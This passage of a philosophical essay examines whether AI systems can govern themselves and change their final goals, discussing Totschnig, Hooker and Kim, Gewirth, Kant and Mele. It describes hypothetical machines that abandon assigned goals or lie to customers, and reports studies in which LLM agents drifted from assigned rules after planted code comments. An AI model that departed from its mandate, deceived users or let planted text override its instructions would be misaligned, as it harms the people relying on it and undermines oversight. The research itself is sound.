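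However, the machine would have to be very sure of the stricter understanding to choose the modest plan. Let p be the probability it gives to useless clip-shaped objects counting after all. Converting everything then has an expected value of 1,000,000 × p clips, and the modest plan is worth 20,000 either way, so the machine will convert everything if p is above 0.02. This assumes that the machine values a clip equally under both understandings, which it need not do, but the example shows that doubt about what its goal means may not be enough to restrain it.

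Petersen allows that specifying the object's alloy, shape and size, without mentioning its use, might avoid the problem. Totschnig thinks even technical terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for example, uses the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second". A modern engineer whose instructions referred to the aether would have to decide whether to treat them as meaningless or work out what whoever wrote them would have wanted had they known that the aether doesn't exist. Lawyers have long argued about how to read old constitutions for much the same reason.

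Defenders can say that the goal is still nominally the same. Omohundro thought that a perfectly rational system would foresee possible changes in its concepts and allow for them, though he admitted that no real system is likely to manage this. Bostrom mentions that an agent might translate its old goal into its new picture of the world. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict what picture a learning machine will end up with. He concludes that its reinterpretation of the goal is, for all practical purposes, full autonomy.

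A machine that interprets its goal in a way nobody predicted has not necessarily chosen a new one. A cook told to serve no nuts may learn that peanuts are legumes and surprise the owner by serving them, without having chosen a new aim. But when neither the facts nor the original wording settles whether useless clips count as paperclips, the machine has to choose an interpretation. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more definite. On this view, there is no sharp line between working out what one's final ends are and finding means to a vaguer end. For example, Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth over money. Saying that he always wanted happiness and found a better route to it explains very little, because "happiness" is so vague.

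Reinterpreting a goal can therefore amount to choosing one, within limits. The machine that makes paper clips could come to aim at making useful paper clips, and perhaps to care about the people who use them. It is hard to see how reinterpretation could lead the irrigation program from watering crops to a goal involving moths. Petersen hopes reinterpretation would lead much further. He argues that a machine learning a complex goal would have to make sense of what its designers wanted, and then of what other people want, until its reasoning amounted to ethics. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

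### Whether the goal is valid

Totschnig considers his other argument incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand itself, its history and what goals are. It would know that a goal is worth pursuing only if it serves some value or principle, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Those values would depend on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He thinks that a general AI should be expected to change its original goal whichever of these is the source.

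The argument's weak point is the step from understanding justification to needing it. An anthropologist can understand why the members of a religion feel bound to fast without feeling bound to fast herself. Similarly, a machine could know that people want their goals to rest on values, explain this well, and still go back to making paperclips. For the argument to work, the machine must apply the standard to its own goal and act on the result.

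Philosophers dispute whether it ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts theories on which an agent's reasons depend on its desires with theories on which they depend on what is independently valuable. On a value-based theory, a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war does not thereby have a reason to start one. Totschnig's premise seems natural on such a theory, but someone who thinks that reasons come from desires will say that a final goal needs no further support. And even if the value-based theory is true, the madman may still act on his desire. Bostrom makes a related point that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

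Häggström discusses a machine whose only aim is to win at Go. It can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to accept it. Häggström grants that the phrase might instead have an objective meaning, and he doesn't settle whether moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is true.

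If values come from the agent's own will, Totschnig's prediction is also less certain than he suggests. A paperclip-making machine that discovered this about its values could will a new goal, but it could just as well choose to keep the one it has.

The machine would also need a standard for rejecting its old goal, which leads to a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine gives up making clips because they fail some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard is coherence among all of the machine's beliefs and aims, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. For instance, coherence rules out making clips from a material that the machine believes doesn't exist. This may be the best account of how a machine could change a final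 goal for a reason without that reason being another final goal. But very different goals can each be coherent. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering.

Totschnig begins his article by claiming only that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI. That claim requires just one possible machine that acts on its judgement of what is worth pursuing. The finality argument doesn't rule out such a machine, because it covers only machines that judge everything by a fixed function. But he ends by calling the fear of a paper clip machine unfounded, and that requires every general intelligence to treat its goals as needing justification. If he replied that a machine that doesn't do this isn't really a general intelligence, he would be assuming what he has to show.

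### Imperfect reasoners and fixed goals

A published commentary on Totschnig's article, written from the standpoint of computer science, disagrees with both sides. It argues that a rational agent can change its utility function. The finality argument assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, but no agent has a perfect model of the world, so a machine might alter its utility function without expecting to. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) separately analyses two imperfections an agent can have: poor choice of actions and inaccurate knowledge.

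A machine doesn't choose a change it didn't foresee, just as a person doesn't choose a change in personality caused by a head injury. The commentary's other cases are more relevant. A machine with little time or memory may take the first plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. If the clip machine accepts any plan that yields at least 1,000 clips, switching its goal to stamps passes the test as well as keeping its goal does. Some branches of AI don't give the system a quantity to maximise. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state that the system either has or hasn't brought about, such as having enough paper clips. Either sort of machine could adopt a new goal without being irrational, but its old goal would give it no reason to prefer stamps to anything else.

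The commentary also questions whether an agent with a fixed final goal must lack full autonomy. A machine might, for example, have the good of humanity as its unchanging aim. It would make paper clips while people needed them, then switch to something more useful. It might adopt and drop such a variety of other aims that most people would call it fully autonomous. Totschnig would presumably answer that the machine still could not change its highest goal.

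Kant's account of autonomy supports the commentary on this point. A person who is autonomous in this sense may accept the same moral law throughout life. If so, the ability to replace a final goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-government. A machine might show more self-government by examining a goal and keeping it for good reasons than by replacing it. Whether values that designers built in could ever count as the machine's own is a separate problem.

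### Language models and stable goals

In 2020 Totschnig observed that existing systems had narrow world models that stayed fixed while they ran. A self-driving car could learn nothing about life outside road traffic, so it could never come to question the goal of driving safely. An LLM agent, by contrast, uses a model trained on text about almost every subject, including ethics and what paper clips are for. Its operator usually states its goal in ordinary language in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. The question of what counts as a paper clip can therefore come up in ordinary use. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, but its context, the text it is working from, keeps growing and can change what it does.

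It is much less clear what would count as such a system's final goal. It might be the goal in the prompt or a disposition that training produced, or the system might not have one. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) comes close to the last view, claiming that language models form new objectives from the latest prompt instead of carrying old ones forward. If that is right, a model has no lasting final goal to protect or revise.

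*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of how well LLM agents keep the goals that people assign to them. Every agent tested tended to drift further from its goal in long tasks that required it to adapt under pressure, seemingly in part because the agents increasingly copied patterns in their own context.

Newer models did better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while using news and messages to urge them to cut emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 (all money in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (all money in stocks that opposed it). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several kept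 drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

Some of these failures look more like inertia than a change of goal. In one version, the models had to switch from cutting emissions to making profit after a set point. When they took over a long run from GPT-4o-mini, most identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini also drifted less when the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that for some models the apparent drift may come from an ambiguous prompt. This is a small, practical example of Totschnig's point about meaning, since what the model did depended on how it understood its instructions.

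The researchers also edited the system prompt after 15 steps of a 25-step run, replacing the profit goal with an emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering switched. The quick switches don't refute the finality argument. If the final goal was the one in the prompt, the researchers had already given the model Gandhi's pill by editing it, and the argument is only that an agent would refuse the pill beforehand. If the final goal was to follow the system prompt, the edit didn't change that goal.

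Obedience to the prompt doesn't explain all the results, though. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the prompt in every run, but several models that had resisted drift quite well did not. There is also evidence that training leaves models with leanings that can outweigh an assigned goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 programming requests, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth request, but it hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from a rule that protected privacy.

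This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a machine rejecting a goal because of its values, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. One of the planted comments reported that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that the company's legal department had warned of major fines. A conscientious employee might reasonably let such a notice override an earlier instruction without changing any final goal. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to isolate causes and that their rules forced an artificial choice between two values.

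Studies of models' values in general give mixed evidence about whether those values are stable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task when asked five times, though they were highly consistent in mathematics. However, the task was predicting emojis, and a person with firm principles might also answer inconsistently. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned models characters with values taken from a survey and let them talk to one another. By its strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters that GPT-4o played changed their values. But across all the models, the changes that did occur tended towards values that put survival first, so the simulated population gradually diverged from the real one.

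Many LLM agents can hold an assigned goal steady until their context contains enough behaviour that conflicts with it. None of these studies shows that a model has a final goal of its own, and steadiness alone couldn't show it, since a thermostat is steadier than any of these models. The experiments also didn't let a model replace its goal. A better test would let an agent edit its standing instructions after learning that its work no longer served any purpose, for example because nobody used paper any more. If it changed the goal, researchers would need to check whether it could give a reason and whether that reason also guided it in tasks that didn't mention paper clips.

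## Whether freedom from human control amounts to self-government

Independence from human control seems neither sufficient nor necessary for self-government. Even a machine that could replace its final goal, and that nobody could stop, might not govern itself, just as a runaway train is beyond anyone's control but does not direct itself. A nurse may spend a whole shift carrying out a surgeon's instructions and still govern herself throughout, because she understands the purpose of the instructions and would refuse them if the surgeon were drunk.

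The comparison with the train is unfair in one respect, because the moth program makes plans and the train doesn't. The program may even be strongly autonomous in Yamada's sense. Critics can accept this and still deny that it governs itself, because its reasons for changing its goals might make no sense.

### Hooker and Kim's argument

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that a machine with real autonomy could not act unethically. They think AI researchers have confused autonomy with independence, and they cite Luck and d'Inverno's definition as an example. A care robot that merely finds its own means to its goals might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. Hooker and Kim compare the confusion to that of a child who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. On their view, a choice is autonomous only if it has a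 rational basis. They argue in four steps:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

The first step relies on the idea that an action can be explained both by its causes, such as nerve signals or the running of an algorithm, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes, because nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. The same is true of a hiccup. But if someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups, both their nerves and their thought that it might work explain the behaviour. Behaviour with both kinds of explanation is an action, and an agent is a being capable of action.

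On this view, a machine can act even if its program determines everything it does. Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot whose owner understands its program well enough to predict its behaviour. When the owner asks why it hasn't washed the dishes, the robot answers that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water until it had a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if it can routinely give such answers. But Hooker and Kim count a neural network's output as a cause of behaviour rather than a reason for it, so a robot that relied on a neural network would also have to give reasons that someone could test to qualify as an agent.

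The third step brings in ethics. Hooker and Kim assume that the validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. An agent who takes certain reasons to justify an action must therefore take them to justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply. This leads to the generalization principle: an agent must be rational in believing that its reasons are consistent with the assumption that everyone who has them takes the same action. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states the principle in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In simplified notation, let C(x) mean that the reasons apply to x, and A(x) that x takes the action. An agent a may act only if it can rationally believe that

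◇[∀x(C(x) → A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

where ◇ means "it is physically possible that". In words, everyone to whom the reasons apply could take the action while the reasons still applied to a and a took it too.

Hooker and Kim's main example is lying for convenience. Suppose a delivery program has lost a customer's parcel and tells her that it is on its way, because the truth would lead to a tedious exchange of messages. Its reasons are that deceiving her would be convenient and that a lie would deceive her. If those reasons justify the lie, they justify lying for anybody who finds deception convenient. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, the customer wouldn't believe the program, and its second reason would no longer apply. Hooker and Kim conclude that such a liar both adopts a policy of lying for convenience and doesn't adopt it. The liar's reasons are therefore incoherent and can't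 explain the lie. Hooker and Kim aren't predicting that one lie will cause others.

Some lies pass the test. When the Nazi police asked where Anne Frank's family was, workers in the building where the family was hiding said they had no idea. Their purpose was to avoid tipping off the police, and they would have achieved it even if everyone with that purpose lied and the police believed none of them.

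An agent can't pass the generalization test by describing its reasons too narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with instructions to use its siren for non-emergency trips between particular places at particular times. Each instruction covers so few trips that other drivers would keep making way even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all the instructions is to get patients there faster. If every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would ignore sirens.

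Hooker and Kim derive a second principle, respect for autonomy, in a similar way. An agent must not adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to believe interferes with another agent's plan. An agent that interfered with someone for certain reasons would endorse interference with its own plans, because that person could conceivably have the same reasons to interfere with it. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed is not interference, because his plan was to cross if no car was coming.

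### Whether a coherent agent can be wicked

If the argument works, immoral action is impossible. Hooker and Kim accept this, and say that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. Someone who steals a phone is still an agent, because an agent only has to be capable of action. But the theft is not an action, just as a hiccup is not, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame the thief for it. Hooker accepts that agents may not be responsible for their actions, if responsibility implies that they could have chosen otherwise, and thinks ethics does better without the notion.

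On this view, if it was wrong to let the crops die, then letting them die was not the moth program's action, and the program could never be to blame for anything, however autonomous it became. This is a serious problem for a theory of moral agency, since a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible.

Kant thought that human beings, though rational, can see what reason requires and do something else, which is why the word "ought" applies to them. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his remarks on the "holy will", a will such as God's that necessarily agrees with the moral law and to which "ought" does not apply. Kant wrote that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, but a will can be under a law and still break it, as a citizen can. In 1888 Henry Sidgwick complained that Kant used "freedom" in two senses,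 sometimes for what people have only when they act rationally and sometimes for the ability to choose between right and wrong. Hooker and Kim's machine has freedom in the first sense, but blame requires freedom in the second sense.

It is also doubtful that a wrongdoer's reasons must be incoherent. A customer who learns that the delivery program lied to avoid a tedious conversation understands why it lied. The program reasonably expected her to believe it because most such messages are true. Hooker and Kim say that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing. They allow that a driver who avoids a safe bridge because an old accident makes crossing it unpleasant has a coherent explanation. The liar's reasons explain the lie at least as well. They become contradictory only if choosing to lie means choosing that everyone should lie, which may be true of a liar who claims to be justified.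 But an agent can act on a reason without claiming that it justifies anything, and the delivery program might not care whether its lie was justified.

Some cruel acts also pass the generalization test. A man who poisons a rival out of revenge could still achieve his aim, the rival's death, if everyone with a similar grudge did the same. The moth program also passes when it stops irrigating to free up computing time. If every irrigation program did that, farmers would stop using them, and the moth program would have all the computing time it needed for its catalogue.

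Hooker and Kim would therefore have to appeal to respect for autonomy, since the poisoner interferes with his rival's plans and the program interferes with the families'. But accepting that someone has a reason to interfere with you is different from deciding that they should succeed. A chess player accepts that her opponent has as good a reason to ruin her plans as she has to ruin his, but she doesn't thereby decide to lose. Victims, unlike chess players, haven't agreed to the interference. Even so, a ruthless agent that granted its victims would be justified in doing the same to it, and made sure they never got the chance, would seem coherent as well as wicked.

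The argument is more useful as a guide to designing machines. To meet Hooker and Kim's standard, a machine would have to give its reasons and work out what would happen if everyone acted on them, for instance whether drivers would start to ignore sirens. It wouldn't need to write its own code or pay for its own electricity.

### Gewirth's argument from having purposes

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth also tried to derive morality from agency, but his account leaves wrongdoing possible. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is logically committed to recognising that other people's interests matter. If he was right, this would fill a gap in the argument that relies on a machine programming itself and having its own energy and goals.

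The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument, which Gewirth first set out in *Reason and Morality* (1978). An agent has to reason from its own point of view, roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose that I consider good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Other people should therefore not interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
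4. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So all agents have the same right.

In the first step, "good" means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar considers burglary good. The conclusion supports Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own, and to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves if they can do so without comparable sacrifice. A moth program that followed this principle would probably have left the water on.

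Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's argument to limit what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do, meaning machines at least as capable of purposive action and reasoning as people. Kornai hoped that a proof of Gewirth's principle would bind machines in the same way as a mathematical proof. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however it rewrites its code. Kornai also called for a version of the proof that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, and in 2019 added a proof of a stronger variant of the principle. *Safety without alignment* (2023) holds that the principle binds any human or AGI if Gewirth's argument is sound, and presents the computer-checked proof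 as a step towards machines that have morality.

A computer check of Gewirth's argument shows that its conclusion follows from the premises the researchers encoded. A machine might still reject one of those premises, and the most doubtful is that needing something commits an agent to claiming a right to it. A burglar needs his freedom to keep burgling, so he wants the police to leave him alone, but he needn't think they have a duty to. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Gewirth considered the later step, from a claim about oneself to a claim about all agents, purely logical. But if the burglar never claims a right for himself, he has none to extend to others, and he can accept that every agent needs freedom while caring only about his own.

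Kornai reports similar scepticism among philosophers. E. J. Bond objected that Gewirth treats wickedness as a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai welcomes this implication and hopes that more competent machines would restrain less competent ones.

Even if Gewirth's principle were soundly proved, a machine could still violate it, whereas no machine could square the circle. People violate one another's rights every day, and if Gewirth is right, they only contradict themselves by doing so. Kornai admits that this is a mild penalty and that agents live with contradictions all the time. A machine could also accept the principle but deny that humans are agents, much as people have denied their opponents' rights by calling them subhuman. Hooker is not certain that Gewirth's argument is valid beyond human agents.

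Gewirth's theory, however, allows for blame. His burglar acts for a purpose and does wrong. If the argument is sound, a machine that has purposes and can follow the reasoning has moral obligations that it can fail to meet. Such a machine is closer to the ordinary idea of a moral agent than one that cannot do wrong.

### Whether anyone could or should build a Kantian machine

According to White, Tonkens thinks that machine ethics fails whether or not engineers can build a machine that is autonomous in Kant's sense. If they can't, their machines will always need human direction. If they can, they violate Kant's ethics by creating a rational being merely as a means to their ends. They would also owe it respect and human-like rights and status, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists don't want to grant. The machine ethicists' ideal is closer to a military robot that can't withhold fire when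 given a sound order, and Tonkens regards that inability as a lack of freedom.

White agrees that obedient tools are not Kantian moral agents, but argues that people are morally required to create fully autonomous machines and must give rights to properly built ones. This argument relies partly on a social idea of autonomy. The Greeks applied the word to cities whose members lived by their own customs, and White thinks that being a person means taking part in a community's shared life, which a robot could do. White is much more critical of the "moral governor", Ronald Arkin's term for a pre-programmed guidance system in a robot. The phrase is almost a contradiction in Kant's terms, because an agent under such a governor doesn't give itself the law.

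Tonkens's first charge, that building the machine is itself wrong, is weaker than it looks, because Kant forbade using a rational being merely as a means, and people can have a use in mind for a being and still respect it. A couple who have a child partly to have someone run the farm don't wrong the child if they let the child leave. The charge about rights is harder to answer. Hooker accepts a version of it for the household robot, which its owner must not throw away just to get a newer one. White's claim that people must build such machines needs further support, because failing to build a machine doesn't wrong it.

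Other Kantians think this problem will never arise, because machines can't have the required will. Manna and Nath use Kant's example of a merchant who charges everyone a fair price, as duty requires, but does so because it is good for business. They think machines are at best like this merchant, because they follow rules that programmers chose to make users happy. Kant's categorical imperative is an unconditional command to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. Manna and Nath argue that once programmers encode this command, it becomes an instruction for achieving somebody's goals and is no longer unconditional. They add that machines can't go beyond their programming, whereas Kant placed free will outside the chain of natural causes.

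Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, emphasise a conflict between inclination and the moral law that they think only people experience. People are autonomous when they follow the law. A Kantian agent must also be able to turn its maxims, the personal principles on which it acts, into laws for everyone. Chakraborty and Bhuyan think machines lack this ability too.

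A machine's lack of inner conflict doesn't settle whether it governs itself, because a holy will has no such conflict either and Kant didn't consider it less rational. The argument from natural causes would also rule out human freedom, since Kant thought that human behaviour belongs to the natural order too. Manna and Nath agree with him that empirical evidence can't capture the freedom behind that behaviour. If so, nobody could show that a machine lacks this freedom by inspecting its code. In a passage that Manna and Nath quote, Kant also extends the moral law beyond human beings to all finite beings that have reason and will.

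The merchant example is harder to answer. A machine might behave well for years only because its makers trained it to please people. But machines may behave well for different reasons, so this may not be true of all of them.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that an AI system that feels nothing isn't really the author of its own idea of a good life, because it lacks the independence that people may have. The political philosopher John Rawls thought citizens must be able to choose such an idea for themselves, but he didn't think the influence of families and the state takes this ability away. *Artificial Persons* concludes that requiring freedom from all outside influence would be too demanding for people as well as machines. Deliberately designing a machine may still differ from raising a child in a way that matters.

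### Autonomy as the absence of authority

Much of the literature on AI policy doesn't need Kant's idea, because it is mainly about who is in charge. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines autonomy as self-government and infers that in AI it involves "the absence of direct, real-time human intervention". This doesn't follow, as the runaway train shows. But the paper's practical concern is AI that operates without responsible human oversight, and independence is the relevant idea for that concern.

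Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines autonomy more carefully, in terms of authority. To qualify as an agent, a system must have standing commitments, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, select behaviour within constraints, and adjust in response to feedback. A runaway train meets none of these conditions, so it is not an agent. An agent is autonomous at a given time if nobody then holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation that records what the agent may do on someone's behalf. If a mandate exists, the agent is delegated.

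The origin of an agent's goals does not affect whether it is autonomous. An agent could get every goal from its makers and still be autonomous if they kept no authority over how it pursued them. A self-driving car is usually a delegated system, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira also distinguishes authority from ownership. A vendor may run an agent and be able to shut it down while a customer holds the mandate. If nobody holds a mandate, the agent's owner is responsible for it.

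This definition suits questions of governance because investigators can apply it without settling whether a machine has free will. They only need to ask who authorised the system, what the authorisation covered and who could revoke it. The definition also distinguishes a machine that disobeys from one that nobody has authority over. The cooperative had presumably not given up its authority when the moth program stopped irrigating, so the program was still a delegated agent, although it was violating its mandate. It would have become autonomous only if the cooperative had released it.

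But the definition leaves open whether the program is a moral agent. If the cooperative revoked the mandate at noon, the program would become autonomous at that moment, even though its code and its understanding of what the families had lost would be unchanged. Revoking the mandate therefore couldn't give it an ability to act for moral reasons that it had lacked before. Working under a mandate doesn't prevent someone from being a moral agent either, since most employees work under one. Under Ferreira's rule, the owner is responsible for an autonomous agent, so "autonomous" here does not mean "able to answer for itself".

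### The proposal to call machines independent

The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends calling machines "independent" instead of "autonomous", which might clear up some of this confusion. It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that robots and AI lack all three because their programming and external inputs determine what they do. A care robot, for example, can remind a patient to take medicine but can't make a moral judgment about whether it should. The article also warns that people who call machines autonomous may give up their own responsibility for what the machines do. It concedes that a conscious machine able to revise its own ethical framework would reopen the debate.

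The recommendation to call such machines "independent" rather than "autonomous" is better than the argument for it. If people's actions also have causes, that argument would count against human autonomy too. But people can adopt the new word without accepting the argument. Engineers can check whether a machine is independent, and an independent machine might also turn out to be self-governing.

Much official language uses "autonomous" to mean independent of human control. Hooker and Kim cite a California law that defines autonomous vehicle technology by its ability to drive without a human operator's active control or monitoring. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Hooker and Kim say that such definitions describe independence, and they want policy to ensure that independent machines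 are also truly autonomous. They add that the philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith coined "orthonomy" for autonomy that responds to reasons, as opposed to mere independence.

"Independent" would need a consistent meaning, which it doesn't yet have. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino call a robot autonomous if it can operate without external intervention, and "not only autonomous but also independent" if it makes all its decisions without human intervention. They therefore treat independence as a stronger condition than autonomy, but a robot that meets it still falls short of autonomy in the Cape Town article's sense.

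## Whether being designed by others rules out autonomy

Most arguments against robot responsibility point to a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness. Roboticists can then answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting a robot consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those that reasons best support. They object only that engineers gave the robot these capacities and the values it acts on.

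### Ann and Beth

The objection draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argued in 1995 that autonomy depends on an agent's history. Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working long hours and, on reflection, approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

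Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Their psychology is now the same in every relevant way, so the difference must lie in their past. This is the history condition, under which an agent is autonomous only if it acquired its values in the right way.

Mele makes part of the condition precise. A value is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology prevents the agent from doing anything that would let it drop the value or greatly weaken it. An agent compelled to have a value in this way does not hold it authentically, unless the agent arranged the compulsion. Beth did not arrange hers, unlike someone who pays a hypnotist to make them loathe cigarettes.

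A new robot, unlike Beth, has no earlier values for anyone to remove. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. Those values are still compelled, even though the devil overrode nothing to instill them. Hakli and Mäkelä compare engineers to this devil. A robot may learn to behave in ways its designers never predicted, but without an initial objective it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the reward function provides that objective. Engineers chose it and the robot can't shed it, so the robot's responsibility for what it does as a result is in doubt.

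However, Hakli and Mäkelä say only that such values "seem to be practically unsheddable". In many trained systems, the reward function is part of the training software, and developers don't include it in the system they deploy. The system keeps the dispositions that training produced, and it may or may not be able to change them. The claim also fits poorly with their initial concession that a robot can adopt the values it finds best supported, since such a robot can presumably drop some of the others.

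Hakli and Mäkelä's own human example supports the same conclusion. A soldier's son takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone can even imagine this story with a robot in it. If a robot could change this way, it was able to shed the values it gave up, so by Mele's definition those values were not compelled.

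### Wolf's android

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human, although a programmer determines its every choice and thought. She concluded that people should regard it as a mechanic regards a car that won't start, rather than feel gratitude or resentment towards it. She reasoned that the android does not ultimately control its values, personality or actions, and is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

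Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that Wolf's programmer is really an operator. In her story the programmer stays connected to the android and sets its responses from moment to moment, so the android is more like a remote-controlled submarine. Resenting it makes sense because its acts are the operator's. The example therefore shows little about a machine whose makers program it and then leave it alone.

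A thought experiment from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi concerns Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs a gun with strings and pulleys to shoot anyone who opens his door. If it kills the postman, Ted is the one who belongs in a secure hospital. Ted then builds an armed robot that compares visitors' faces with a database of friends and adds anyone he chats to normally at the door. The robot spares the regular postman but kills the replacement who comes when he is ill. Ted is again the one to lock up, supposedly because a designed and programmed machine has only derived agency, which it gets from its maker. On this view, a machine designed by another machine also has only derived agency, one step further removed from the original maker.

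But Ted's robot doesn't understand what killing is, and nobody would blame a robot like that even if it had formed by chance. To show that design matters, the example would need a robot that knew what it was doing to the postman.

### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, explains more fully what might be wrong with design itself. Suppose that X wants Z to suffer, and secretly stands ready to stop Y from doing anything that would spare Z. If Y ruins Z's reputation, Y may still be responsible, because Y may really have wanted to do it. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of sparing Z, Y isn't responsible.

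Courtenage thinks that designing a machine resembles tampering with someone's mind. People build machines to achieve their own goals and need some assurance that the machines will pursue them, so they decide what a machine wants as well as what it can do. The machine then acts on its own beliefs and desires, but its makers supplied them.

Companies also have founders who wrote down their purposes. Courtenage thinks a company can still be responsible, because it is made up of people whose wills the founders did not design and who can change its aims. But Hakli and Mäkelä argue that because the members stay in control, it would be unfair to blame the company in its own right. They accept that this argument doesn't apply to robots, which can go on acting without their makers, so they appeal to the robot's history instead.

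The comparison with covert manipulation depends partly on Courtenage's assumption that the machine is unaware of its design. This assumption has become less safe. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training to shape the behaviour of its language model, Claude. The document describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read, so the influence is hardly covert.

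Knowing where a value came from doesn't guarantee being able to drop it, though. If the brainwashers told Beth what they had done, she would judge it by her new values and might well be grateful.

### What separates upbringing from engineering

The usual reply to the history argument is that genes, parents and schools form people too, and nobody chooses those. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to the wrong kind of outside cause, but they still have to explain why engineering is the wrong kind and upbringing the right kind. They used the history argument again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

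Mele's idea of compulsion doesn't settle whether being designed by others rules out autonomy, because people also have values that they can't shed and never arranged to have. Few parents could make themselves stop caring whether their children live. This concern came from evolution and not from an engineer, but Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent.

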